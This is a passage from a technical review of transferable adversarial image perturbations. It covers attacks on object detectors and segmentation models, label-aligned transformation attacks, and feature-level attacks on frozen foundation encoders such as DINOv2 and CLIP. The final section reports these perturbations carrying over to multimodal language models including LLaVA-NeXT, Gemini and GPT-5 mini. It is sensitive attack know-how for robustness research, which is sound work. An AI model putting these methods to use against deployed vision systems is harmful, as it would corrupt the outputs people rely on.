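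Published tests of whether CKA predicts transfer appear to cover only classifiers. The closest is *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional classifiers under 14 attack settings and found no attack for which similarity and transfer were consistently correlated. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest success rates for some types of attack.

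They then trained a decision tree to predict success rates from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For targeted attacks that use no gradients, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point. Across all untargeted attacks, only 4% were that close, and the tree's squared error was 25% larger than if it had always guessed the average. The good result on targeted attacks may not come from similarity at all, because the number of layers nearly identifies each network and the tree could have learned which networks are easy to fool.

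The data are also a weak test because the similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. It also looks odd that several transferred attacks succeeded 94% of the time, when attacks on the networks they came from succeeded only 87% of the time on average.

They found that features were most similar in the early layers, less similar in the middle and somewhat more similar again near the end. This counts against the idea that attacks on middle layers transfer well because networks are most alike there. It fits better with the other explanation, that pixel changes can distort the middle layers the most.

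The eleven models that Chen and colleagues tested would allow a direct test across tasks, with 110 combinations of surrogate and target. For each combination, researchers could run a feature-level attack and record the CKA between the two backbones on clean images, how far the target's features move, and how much its score drops. The feature movement would distinguish perturbations that failed to disrupt the target's features from those that disrupted them but had little effect on the output of its head.

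## How image scale, position and output format weaken transfer

A feature-level attack can fail even when two models compute similar features. The attacker computes the perturbation at one image size, but the target model may resize the image, and the perturbation with it, before computing features. A detector then turns its features into boxes in several steps, some of which could mask the disruption. That would contradict the third premise of the case for feature-level attacks, that disrupted features ruin any output.

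### From a 224-pixel image to a list of boxes

Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation on a classifier that takes 224-by-224 images. The target is a two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, that works at 800 by 800. The perturbation can lose strength at five points:

1. The detector enlarges the image about 3.6 times. A stripe one pixel wide becomes three or four pixels wide, so filters of a fixed size respond to it differently. Interpolation also weakens the pattern. If one pixel value has changed by +16 and its neighbour by −16, a new pixel halfway between them has not changed at all.
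2. Many detectors have a "neck" between the backbone and the head, which combines feature maps of several sizes. With cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, the image gives grids of 100 by 100, 50 by 50 and 25 by 25. The fine grids serve small objects and the coarse grids serve large ones, so an attack that mainly disrupts one grid may miss some objects.
3. The detector proposes hundreds of candidate boxes, often with many on the same object, and the attack has to spoil all of them. If each of 20 boxes on a dog had an independent 10% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 88% of the time. In practice the boxes share features and often fail together.
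4. Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so lowering them all equally has no effect until some fall below the detector's threshold. If the three "dog" boxes in the earlier example of average precision had scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, halving the scores would change nothing by itself. With a threshold of 0.35, it would delete the third box and lower the average precision from 0.83 to 0.50.
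5. Where boxes overlap heavily, the detector keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the rest as duplicates. If the attack ruins the best box, the runner-up can take its place. This step can also help the attacker, because a badly placed box with a high score can delete a correct one.

Semantic segmentation has no proposals, confidence thresholds or duplicate detections, so no other candidate can replace a wrong label. However, many segmentation models also combine several scales, and each pixel's label depends on a wide area around it.

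The steps after the backbone seem to protect detectors very little. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked the backbone features of four detectors whose weights they had, using NRDM and FDA, neither of which uses the detector's loss. The detectors scored between 52 and 66 mAP on clean images. With a perturbation budget of only 5, NRDM reduced all four to 1.0 or below. FDA reduced three to 0.1 or below and the fourth, a Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, to 8.8. Disrupting the features was therefore enough to ruin the boxes. When a perturbation from another model fails, it is more likely because it did not disrupt the target's features enough.

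Resizing an image can weaken transfer. In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations at full size and then ran the same model on smaller versions of the altered images. The table gives the mIoU scores. On clean images at full size, FCN8s scored 69.10 and PSPNet scored 78.55.

| Model | Full size | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
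| FCN8s (VGG-16) | 0.97 | 10.67 | 50.74 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | 2.17 | 56.11 | 64.0 |

Halving the image size removed most of the attack's effect, even though the model's weights had not changed. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* accordingly lists transfer to another resolution as a separate kind of transfer.

Resizing does not always protect the target, though. Lu and colleagues computed their perturbations at 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels and still reduced Faster R-CNN to 2.8 mAP. An attacker can also design a perturbation for several sizes. *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes perturbations with a budget of 10 whose effect on YOLOv3 differs when the image is scaled by 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

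### The claim that cropping defeats the attack

Gurbaxani and Mishra's *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* blames cropping and scaling for the failure of classifier attacks on detectors. In their main example, they altered a photograph of a Labrador until ResNet-50 labelled it "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. Removing one row of pixels lowered the confidence to 50.25%, and removing two columns as well changed the label to "golden retriever". Magnifying the image or rotating it by one degree restored the label "Labrador retriever", while making it 50% brighter left the label as "tennis ball". They argue that the perturbation loses its effect on detectors because detectors crop each object before classifying it.

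The tested detectors all run the backbone over the whole, uncropped image. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN then crop the feature map, so the features inside each box still come from the full perturbation. RetinaNet has no separate cropping step.

The evidence is also limited, because Gurbaxani and Mishra show only single example images and give no detection scores. Two of their three attacks targeted one chosen label, which is easily lost when the image changes. After the crop, the Labrador was labelled "golden retriever", which was still wrong, so an attacker who wanted any wrong label would have succeeded. The third attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, which leaves little margin for later changes to the image.

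*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) reports that rotating altered images by one degree can even improve transfer between classifiers.

### Transfer between segmentation models

Xiao, Deng and colleagues, in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, trained three copies of one segmentation model from different random starting weights. They altered street scenes so that one copy would output a label map in the shape of Hello Kitty. That copy gave at least 96% of the pixels the intended label, but the shape rarely appeared in the output of the other two.

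This is a very demanding test of transfer, because Xiao and colleagues compared the second model's output with the attacker's picture. A map that was badly wrong but didn't show the cat counted as a failure. Their other targets were similar, such as a single class for the whole image. As a control, they showed that chosen labels did transfer between classifiers with the same architecture, but those classifiers worked on handwritten digits and CIFAR10, where the attacker needs only one label out of ten.

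In one study, researchers cut overlapping patches of 512 by 512 pixels from each image, ran the model on each patch and compared the labels in the overlap. The labels mostly agreed on clean images and often disagreed on attacked ones. With ten pairs of patches, this test perfectly separated clean Cityscapes images from attacked ones. The effect of a perturbation on a pixel therefore depends on how much of the surrounding image the model receives.

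Gu and colleagues tested attacks with the easier goal of making segmentation models wrong in any way, using a budget of about 8. They found that overfitting to the surrogate only partly explained the poor transfer. With ResNet backbones, transfer began to decline after about five steps. With a VGG-16 backbone, it had not declined after 10,000 steps, but it was limited. They attribute this limit to the different scales at which segmentation models recognise objects.

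To counter this, they resize the image and its label map at each step by the same random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The table gives the target's mIoU on PASCAL VOC.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean | Fixed size | Random size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8s (VGG-16) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | 78.17 | 31.95 | 9.69 |
| FCN8s (VGG-16) | PSPNet (ResNet-101) | 79.11 | 40.32 | 20.38 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | FCN8s (VGG-16) | 69.10 | 44.17 | 19.95 |
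| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-50) | 78.17 | 6.57 | 2.56 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-101) | 80.55 | 38.98 | 18.57 |

Even the fixed-size attack on FCN8s cut DeepLabv3's score by 59%, so transfer between segmentation models is not rare if any error counts as success. Random resizing made the attack much stronger and also lowered the score of the half-size version of FCN8s from 50.74 to 10.40.

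The rows with FCN8s as the surrogate are the best evidence for the scale explanation, because both attacks ran for 1,000 steps. With PSPNet, the fixed-size attack stopped at five steps to avoid overfitting, so the gain there combines the effects of scale and the number of steps. The VGG-16 result doesn't rule out overfitting entirely, because a perturbation can depend on details of its surrogate from the start, even if more steps never make its transfer worse.

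Random resizing added little to the attack's effect on adversarially trained models. With FCN8s as the surrogate, PSPNet's score fell from 73.46 to 67.66 under the fixed-size attack and to 66.89 under the random-size attack.

### Moving the labels with the image

Random transformations are among the best ways to improve transfer between classifiers, and *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) adapted such attacks to segmentation. But transformations that move parts of the image cause a problem in detection and segmentation that they don't cause in classification. If a dog moves ten pixels to the left, the label "dog" is still correct, but the dog's box and pixel labels are in the wrong place.

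Suppose the left half of a picture is road, the right half is sky, and the attack swaps the halves before computing the gradient. If the label map isn't swapped too, it still has "road" where the picture now shows sky. The attack then raises the loss by lowering the probability of "road" at those pixels, which makes "sky", the correct label, more likely.

Liang and Pun, in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, identified this mismatch in March 2026 as the main reason such attacks do poorly on segmentation and detection. Their correction applies the same movement to the labels. At each step, the attack averages the gradient over N transformed copies:

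$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x'} J\left(f(T_i(x')), \; S_i(y)\right)$$

Here T_i is a random transformation, S_i is the part of it that moves image content, and y is the label map or the set of boxes. The uncorrected attack uses y in place of S_i(y). For segmentation, S_i moves the label map. For detection, it recalculates the corners of each box and may split a box that the transformation cuts through.

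The experiment compared four attacks, each with a budget of 10 and ten steps. DEM resizes the image fairly mildly, while SIA, BSR and I-C make stronger changes, including shuffling blocks. The surrogates were DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 backbone for segmentation and the small version of YOLOv5 for detection. The table averages the scores of nine segmentation models on Cityscapes and ten detectors on COCO, including the surrogates. Without an attack, the averages were 66.20 mIoU for segmentation and 40.15 mAP for detection.

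| Attack | Segmentation, uncorrected | Segmentation, corrected | Detection, uncorrected | Detection, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEM | 8.25 | 6.59 | 10.82 | 3.85 |
| SIA | 14.20 | 6.61 | 12.18 | 2.85 |
| BSR | 39.96 | 10.14 | 21.08 | 5.60 |
| I-C | 30.29 | 14.06 | 27.16 | 4.81 |

The gains from the correction were generally larger for attacks that move image content further. With BSR, the uncorrected attack left its own surrogate, DeepLabv3, at 38.62 mIoU even though it had the model's weights, while the corrected attack left it at 3.90. A wrong gradient can explain the uncorrected attack's failure on its own surrogate, whereas overfitting to that surrogate can't.

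Gu and colleagues had already applied the same correction to one transformation by resizing the label map with the image. Liang and Pun extend it to shuffling, rotation and other movements. They can't yet explain why I-C, which is usually the strongest of the four on classifiers, was the weakest on segmentation after the correction.

### Attacks that use no labels

Dispersion reduction doesn't need this correction because it uses only the standard deviation of the altered image's features, which doesn't depend on where the values are. An attacker can therefore rotate or shuffle the image at every step without creating a mismatch.

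Attacks that compare altered features with clean ones can have a similar problem. NRDM compares two feature maps cell by cell, so if the attacker rotates only the altered image, many cells no longer show the same part of the scene. Applying the same transformation to the clean image solves this without any labels:

$$\max_{x'} \; \|F_k(T(x')) - F_k(T(x))\|_2^2$$

FDA would also need this step, because it chooses which activations to raise and lower from their positions in the clean feature map.

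Ding and colleagues instead use a small mismatch to their advantage. Their attack, Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD), maximises

$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j} \left(F_{ij}(T(x')) - k \, F_{ij}(x)\right)^2$$

where F_ij is value j in stage i of the backbone, N_i is the number of values in that stage, and k is 3. Only the altered image goes through the transformation T, which rotates it by up to 7 degrees or enlarges it by up to 10%, and then blurs it.

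Suppose a feature on an object has a clean value of 2, so the reference value is 6. In the altered image, the value starts near 2. Lowering it increases its distance from the reference, so the attack suppresses the feature. Just outside the object, the clean value might be 0.1 and the reference value 0.3. A small rotation can move part of the object there and raise the value to 1.5. Raising it further now increases the distance, so the attack strengthens a feature where there should be none. The detector misses the real object and may draw false boxes around it.

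The movements have to stay small for this to work. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the axis by about 12 pixels, which is less than half a cell in a grid with 32-pixel cells. OSFD's loss uses no labels, but OSFD uses the object boxes to choose the centre of rotation and the amount of enlargement, so it isn't fully label-free.

Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 VOC images with a perturbation budget of 5 and 200 steps. For each surrogate, the table gives the average mAP of the seven other detectors, which was between 61 and 64 on clean images. TOG uses the detector's own loss. All the competing attacks also used momentum and DIM's random resizing.

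| Surrogate (backbone) | TOG | NRDM | FDA | OSFD with DIM's resizing | Full OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | 37.3 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| VFNet (ResNet-50) | 21.5 | 13.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 13.0 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin) | 12.3 | 12.3 | 43.7 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

OSFD did the most damage with every surrogate. Ding and colleagues describe NRDM as the special case of "OSFD with DIM's resizing" in which k is 1, so the gap between those two columns comes from the larger k. OSFD's transformations also strengthened the attack. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, removing all of them raised the average score from 3.9 to 19.5, while removing only rotation raised it to 6.2. Removing only resizing or only blur had a smaller effect.

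The results give less support to feature-level attacks in general. Ding and colleagues say that TOG generally transfers less well than NRDM, but NRDM transferred better from only two of the four surrogates. All the surrogates and targets were also detectors, so OSFD's success is only weak evidence of how well it would transfer from a classifier.

### GenSeg and three segmentation tasks

In *GenSeg*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained perturbation generators for semantic, instance and panoptic segmentation. Instance segmentation outlines each separate object, and panoptic segmentation also labels background areas such as sky. The generator pushes the features of a fixed ResNet-50 away from their clean values, with extra weight on positions that have changed little so far. It also uses human-made masks to push features away from the average for their class and to bring the averages of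 different classes together.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the alignment problem by leaving out transformations that move the image. They added random noise instead, which increased the mIoU lost by a semantic segmentation model from 45.7 to 55.4 points.

The cross-task test used a generator trained on Cityscapes with panoptic masks to attack semantic and instance segmentation models on other datasets. Those models lost 16% to 26% of their scores at a perturbation budget of 8. The test changed both the dataset and the task, but other results in the same paper help separate their effects. The table gives the percentage of mIoU that two semantic segmentation models lost.

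| Generator's training data | PSPNet, VOC | DeepLabv3, VOC | PSPNet, ADE20K | DeepLabv3, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, semantic masks | 70 | 70 | 31.8 | 33.9 |
| Cityscapes, semantic masks | 28.5 | 35.8 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| Cityscapes, panoptic masks | 26.3 | 21.9 | 16.0 | 17.4 |

On VOC, changing only the generator's training dataset cut the loss from 70% to between 28% and 36%. Switching to panoptic masks cut it by another 2 to 14 percentage points, so most of the drop came from the dataset rather than the task.

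Even the smaller drop may have little to do with the task. In the published formulas, the masks affect the objective only through class averages, and merging a class's separate object masks gives its semantic mask. Both tasks also use the same 19 Cityscapes classes and the same ResNet-50. The two generators should therefore have had nearly the same training objective, and chance or unreported details could explain the difference.

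### Transfer between detector families

Detectors from different families differ in their necks, heads and training as well as their backbones. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that a pattern made for YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2, but patterns made for YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Transfer also depended on direction. Patterns made for D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO models, while patterns made for YOLO models succeeded 16.19% to 61.90% of the time on D-DETR.

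These were visible patterns on clothing, so the rates don't directly apply to faint perturbations of a whole image. The rates also conflict with another result in the same paper, in which a pattern made for YOLOv2 succeeded on Faster R-CNN 79% of the time.

Attacks that perturb the whole image can also transfer between detectors. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that images altered to fool a YOLOv8 model succeeded 80.44% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 84.37% on RetinaNet, compared with 16.23% for DAG. In tests by Ding and colleagues, perturbations from YOLOv3 reduced Faster R-CNN's score by 40% with TOG and 79% with OSFD. With the label correction, DEM perturbations from YOLOv5 lowered Faster R-CNN from 33.70 to 1.72 mAP at a budget of 10. The same attack lowered SSD, which has a VGG-16 backbone, less, from 24.92 to 9.77.

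## Tasks that share one pretrained encoder

Many of the failures so far occurred because attackers had the wrong backbone. Foundation models, which are large networks trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks, often remove that obstacle. In vision, the reusable part is usually called the "encoder", and it serves as the backbone.

### What the attacker gains from a public encoder

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs so that a picture and its caption get similar features. DINOv2's training used only images, and mainly taught a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. DINOv2 and the image encoders in many versions of CLIP are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and represent each one by a list of numbers called a token. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-by-224 image gives 256 patch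 tokens, plus one class token that summarises the whole image.

Engineers often freeze a pretrained encoder and train only a new head. *DINOv3* (2025) reports matching or beating the state of the art in detection, segmentation and depth estimation with little added to a frozen encoder.

Every such model computes h_t(E(x)), where E is the frozen encoder and h_t is the head for task t. An attacker who downloads E can compute exactly the same features as the target, so the first two premises of the case for feature-level attacks hold automatically. The third premise, that disrupted features ruin the output of any head, still has to be shown.

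### Pushing a known encoder's features away

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested this directly. Their attack needs no label, head or task. It solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \cos\left(E(x') - \mu, \; E(x) - \mu\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where μ is the encoder's average feature vector over a set of training images. Subtracting μ matters because the features of some encoders lie far from zero. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they lie on opposite sides of their mean, (10, 0). After subtraction, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. In practice the gain was small. On the encoder MAE, it lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%.

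The attack takes 50 PGD steps with a budget of 8. As published, it starts from the clean image, where the gradient is zero, as it is for NRDM. To get a nonzero gradient, the code presumably adds random noise, as NRDM does, or relies on rounding errors. Pulfer and colleagues also fixed the overall strength of the perturbations at a typical change of about 2.6 levels out of 255.

The experiments used simple heads trained on two frozen DINOv2 encoders and compared the proposed attack with attacks that use a head's own loss. The table gives accuracy for classification and mIoU for segmentation on PASCAL VOC.

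| Attack | Small encoder: classification | Small encoder: segmentation | Base encoder: classification | Base encoder: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class-token features | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch-token features | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

Disrupting the patch tokens ruined performance on both tasks almost as thoroughly as each task's own loss did. The classification loss also cut the segmentation scores by 76% and 83%, so an attacker who knows the encoder gains only a little on segmentation by disrupting the tokens instead of using the classification loss. The segmentation loss transferred less well, cutting the classification scores by 58% and 55%.

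The same kind of attack worked on other tasks. On image retrieval with the small DINOv2, mAP on the easy queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6. CLIP's accuracy at classifying images by comparing them with texts fell from 56.0% to 0.03%. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, which passes features from the SigLIP encoder to a language model. Its CIDEr score for captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4, but its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%, though guessing would get about half right.

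Simple heads may make the loss-based attacks look stronger than they are. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) attacked more elaborate segmentation models built on CLIP, such as SAN and DeOP. "Base" and "large" are sizes of CLIP's ViT.

| Attack | SAN, base | DeOP, base | SAN, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 48.65 | 57.70 |
| Loss of SAN, base | 7.12 | 37.21 | 36.54 |
| Dispersion reduction on CLIP, base | 49.06 | 46.07 | 50.78 |
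| Feature distance on CLIP, base | 34.34 | 35.29 | 44.45 |
| Patch misalignment on CLIP, base | 6.13 | 5.69 | 14.37 |

An attack using SAN's own loss cut SAN's score by 87% but DeOP's by only 24%, although both models perform segmentation and build on the same size of CLIP. Misaligning CLIP's patch features cut both scores by at least 88%. The choice of feature objective mattered just as much, since dispersion reduction cut the scores by only 9% and 5%. That weak result fits the toy model's prediction that layer normalisation would cancel a uniform shrinking of the features, but it does not prove that explanation, because the plain feature-distance attack was also fairly weak.

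### Which layer of a transformer to attack

Pulfer and colleagues attacked each of the 12 layers of the small DINOv2 in turn. The table gives the scores for some of them.

| Layer attacked | Class token: accuracy | Class token: mIoU | Patch tokens: accuracy | Patch tokens: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 51.5 | 49.9 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 89.8 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 50.1 |
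| 6 | 91.1 | 63.9 | 60.7 | 42.6 |
| 8 | 64.1 | 44.0 | 9.8 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 6.3 | 23.1 |
| 12 (last) | 7.5 | 19.1 | 0.1 | 11.5 |

Attacks on the last layer worked best overall, and attacks on layers 5 and 6 were among the worst. The VGG-16 results, where middle layers worked best, aren't directly comparable because those attacks had to transfer to other networks. Here, the attacks targeted the same encoder that supplied the gradients, and both heads read its last layer. Nakka and Salzmann likewise found that attacks near the output work on the surrogate but transfer poorly. Pulfer and colleagues did not test whether attacking middle layers would work better against a different encoder.

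It is still odd that attacking layer 3 worked much better than attacking layer 5 or 6, and Pulfer and colleagues do not explain why. They do report that the final class token's similarity to its clean version was 0.7 after the class-token attack on layer 5, compared with 0.1 after the attack on layer 3. Either the attack could not change layer 5 much, or the later layers undid the change. Measuring the change at layer 5 would show which happened.

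### Disrupting attention inside the transformer

In a transformer, attention decides how much each token draws on every other token. Each attention head (a unit inside a layer, unrelated to a task's head) produces a table of weights in which every row adds up to 1. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, try to move these weights to tokens that previously got little. They minimise

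$$L_{attn} = \sum_{h} \frac{1}{(N-1)^2} \sum_{r,c} A_h(r,c) \, A'_h(r,c)$$

where N is the number of tokens, A_h is the clean table for attention head h, A′_h is the altered one, and the sum leaves out the class token. Suppose one row of the clean table is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If nothing changes, the row contributes 0.54. If the altered row is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), it contributes 0.18.

A second term pushes the encoder's output features (the "embedding") away from their clean values. The published formula would pull them together, presumably because of a sign error. Neither term needs labels, texts or a head. In preliminary tests, the last layer's attention was the best target here too, although earlier layers were only slightly worse.

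The encoder was known and unchanged in all the tests below. The budget was 2 for the first two rows and 8 for the others. The first two rows show the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. For captioning and segmentation, lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Task and encoder | Clean | Attention | Embedding | Both | Attack with task information |
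|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT | – | 86.4 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Finding the right text, CLIP | – | 97.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Captioning (CIDEr), CLIP | 129.1 | 7.9 | 19.4 | 7.2 | 88.1 |
| Depth estimation (error), DINOv2 | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 | 2.60 |
| Segmentation (mIoU), DINOv2 | 42.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that embeddings are the better target for tasks about an image's overall meaning, and attention for tasks that depend on spatial detail. The classification and captioning results support this. The segmentation results are weak evidence either way, because both attacks reduced the score to almost nothing, and the difference on depth is small. Depth is also the only task where knowing the head helped greatly, with the task-specific attack raising the error about twice as much as the attention attack. Strongly disrupting the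 features therefore does not guarantee the worst possible output.

Neither Silva and colleagues nor Pulfer and colleagues tested an ordinary object detector on a frozen encoder.

Knowing a frozen encoder is not always enough to reliably attack the systems built on it. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images. Against detectors built on DINOv2, neither PGD nor the paper's own attack, which uses only knowledge of the encoder, ever succeeded more than 62% of the time. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features, but that is hard to reconcile with the results of Pulfer and colleagues, whose attack reduced accuracy to 0.1% on the same family of encoders. The difference may instead come from the task or the attack settings.

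### When engineers change the encoder

Fine-tuning moves the target's weights away from the public ones. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on three public encoders and tested them on versions adapted to ImageNet, either by full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or by LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds small trained matrices to them. The table gives classification accuracy under attack.

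| Encoder and attack | Frozen | LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, features | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2, classification loss | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE, features | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE, classification loss | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN, features | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN, classification loss | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gave almost no protection against the attack, whereas full fine-tuning blocked most of it. On every adapted encoder, the feature-level attack did somewhat worse than the attack that used the classification loss.

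Results on video are similar. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that find and label actions in long videos, using perturbations computed on the public encoder VideoMAE. Three of the four target models use a frozen encoder. The fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes VideoMAE, but with a parameter-efficient method, from the same family as LoRA. The scores are mAP at a perturbation budget of 8.

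| Attack | ActionFormer (frozen) | TriDet (frozen) | DyFaDet (frozen) | AdaTAD (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.40 | 49.85 | 49.85 | 53.17 |
| Feature distance | 6.73 | 6.77 | 7.02 | 19.18 |
| Full method | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 4.07 |

Pushing the features away from their clean values removed about 86% of the frozen models' scores and 64% of AdaTAD's. The full method, which also uses no task information, removed at least 99% of the frozen models' scores and 92% of AdaTAD's. It adds two terms to the feature distance. The first makes each altered frame harder to match with its clean version than with other frames, and the second breaks the similarity between neighbouring frames. Nearly all the gain came from the first term, which cut the average score from 9.93 to 1.42 when added alone. Adding only the second cut it to 9.07.

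Lu, Yu and colleagues explain the effect of fine-tuning through the gradient. For an encoder with m layers, the gradient that reaches the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_m^{\top} \, \nabla_z L$$

where J_i records how layer i responds to its input, and ∇_z L is the gradient at the encoder's output z. A new head on a frozen encoder changes only the last factor. Fine-tuning changes each J_i to J_i + H_i, and the changes multiply. If each of 12 layers scaled the gradient up by 5%, the total would grow by 80%. Changes of direction can compound in the same way, and these are what would weaken an attack. On this account, what matters is how far the weights move.

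That might also explain a result that seems to contradict the ImageNet tests. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, trained a generator G to make any image's features match those of one "threat image" x_t chosen by the attacker:

$$L = 2\,\|E(x + G(x)) - E(x_t)\|_2 + \|G(x)\|_2$$

The second term keeps the change small. If the altered image's features matched the threat image's exactly, every head on the frozen encoder would give both images the same output. The attacker can therefore aim for a particular answer without knowing the task, its labels or its head.

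With ten frozen encoders, the attack produced the threat image's label 61% to 100% of the time on average, depending on the datasets. After fine-tuning on STL10, it still succeeded 97% of the time on average. Lei and colleagues suggest that the encoder's weights had changed very little. This is plausible because STL10 is much smaller than ImageNet, but neither they nor Pulfer and colleagues report how much the weights changed. The fine-tuning test used only classification on small images, and the only other task in the paper is image retrieval.

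Attacks can also fail to transfer from a fine-tuned encoder back to the original. Liu and colleagues used dispersion amplification to attack a detector fine-tuned from CLIP. The attack reduced the detector's mAP to 0.02 but lowered CLIP's matching score by only 8.5%, about the same as an attack that used the detector's loss.

### When the encoder is different

The supplement to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* contains the largest test of transfer between encoders. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on each of 18 encoders and tested them on all 18. Under the feature-level attack, average classification accuracy was 8% when surrogate and target were the same encoder and 78% when they differed. For segmentation, the averages were 10.0 and 54.7 mIoU.

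The next table compares a known encoder with a different one in four studies. The first row covers the four targets with published clean scores.

| Attack | Measure | Same encoder | Different encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulfer and colleagues | Classification accuracy lost | 88–100% | 5–11% on average |
| Silva and colleagues | Images whose correct text no longer ranks first | 99% | 2–6% |
| *As Firm As Their Foundations*, patch misalignment | Score lost by SAN, base | 89% | 43% |
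| Lei and colleagues | Images given the attacker's chosen label | 100% | 73% on average |

The gap is very large in the first two studies, and success on a known encoder cannot be explained by perturbation strength. A perturbation from the small DINOv2 lowered the accuracy of the encoder MSN only from 85.8% on clean images to 85.6%, though it was as strong as the one that destroyed DINOv2's own accuracy.

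Lei and colleagues' encoders had much more in common. All were ResNet-18 networks trained on the same small dataset, CIFAR10, and only the training method differed. Even so, the attack success rate ranged from 4% to nearly 100% depending on the pair. In the *As Firm As Their Foundations* test, the surrogate was a convolutional version of CLIP, so its architecture differed from the target's.

Sharing a training method only sometimes helped attacks transfer in the 18-encoder test. Perturbations from the largest DINOv2 model left the second-largest at 39.3%, but those from the second-largest left the largest at 68.2%. Perturbations from the smallest left the largest at 91.9%. DINOv2's developers trained the smaller versions to imitate the largest one, which may help explain this imbalance.

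Transfer between encoders can be improved. Pulfer and colleagues raised the typical change to about 6.4 levels and used attacks made on one encoder, iBOT, against three others. The feature-level attack reduced their scores to 75.1%, 49.5% and 85.5% with PGD, and to 17.9%, 13.5% and 39.2% with SIA, which transforms parts of the image at random. The SIA scores were 57% to 81% below the clean scores. Attacking the classification loss instead worked slightly better with PGD and slightly worse with SIA. The optimiser and the strength of the perturbation therefore mattered far more than whether the attacker used a task-specific loss.

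Language models that take images as input show the same dependence on the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that transfer between versions of one such model depended mostly on the image encoder, and that sharing a language model did not help much.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports a more favorable result for the attacker, a single perturbation that works across images, CLIP encoders and tasks. In a test by Lu, Yu and colleagues on the video-and-language model LLaVA-NeXT, X-Transfer changed 32% of correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 61% for their own attack on that model's encoder. Perturbations made using the same encoder, at a budget of 16, changed 49% of correct answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% from GPT-5 mini. The attack probably did transfer to these models' unknown encoders, but without a random-noise control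 it is unclear how many answers would have changed anyway.

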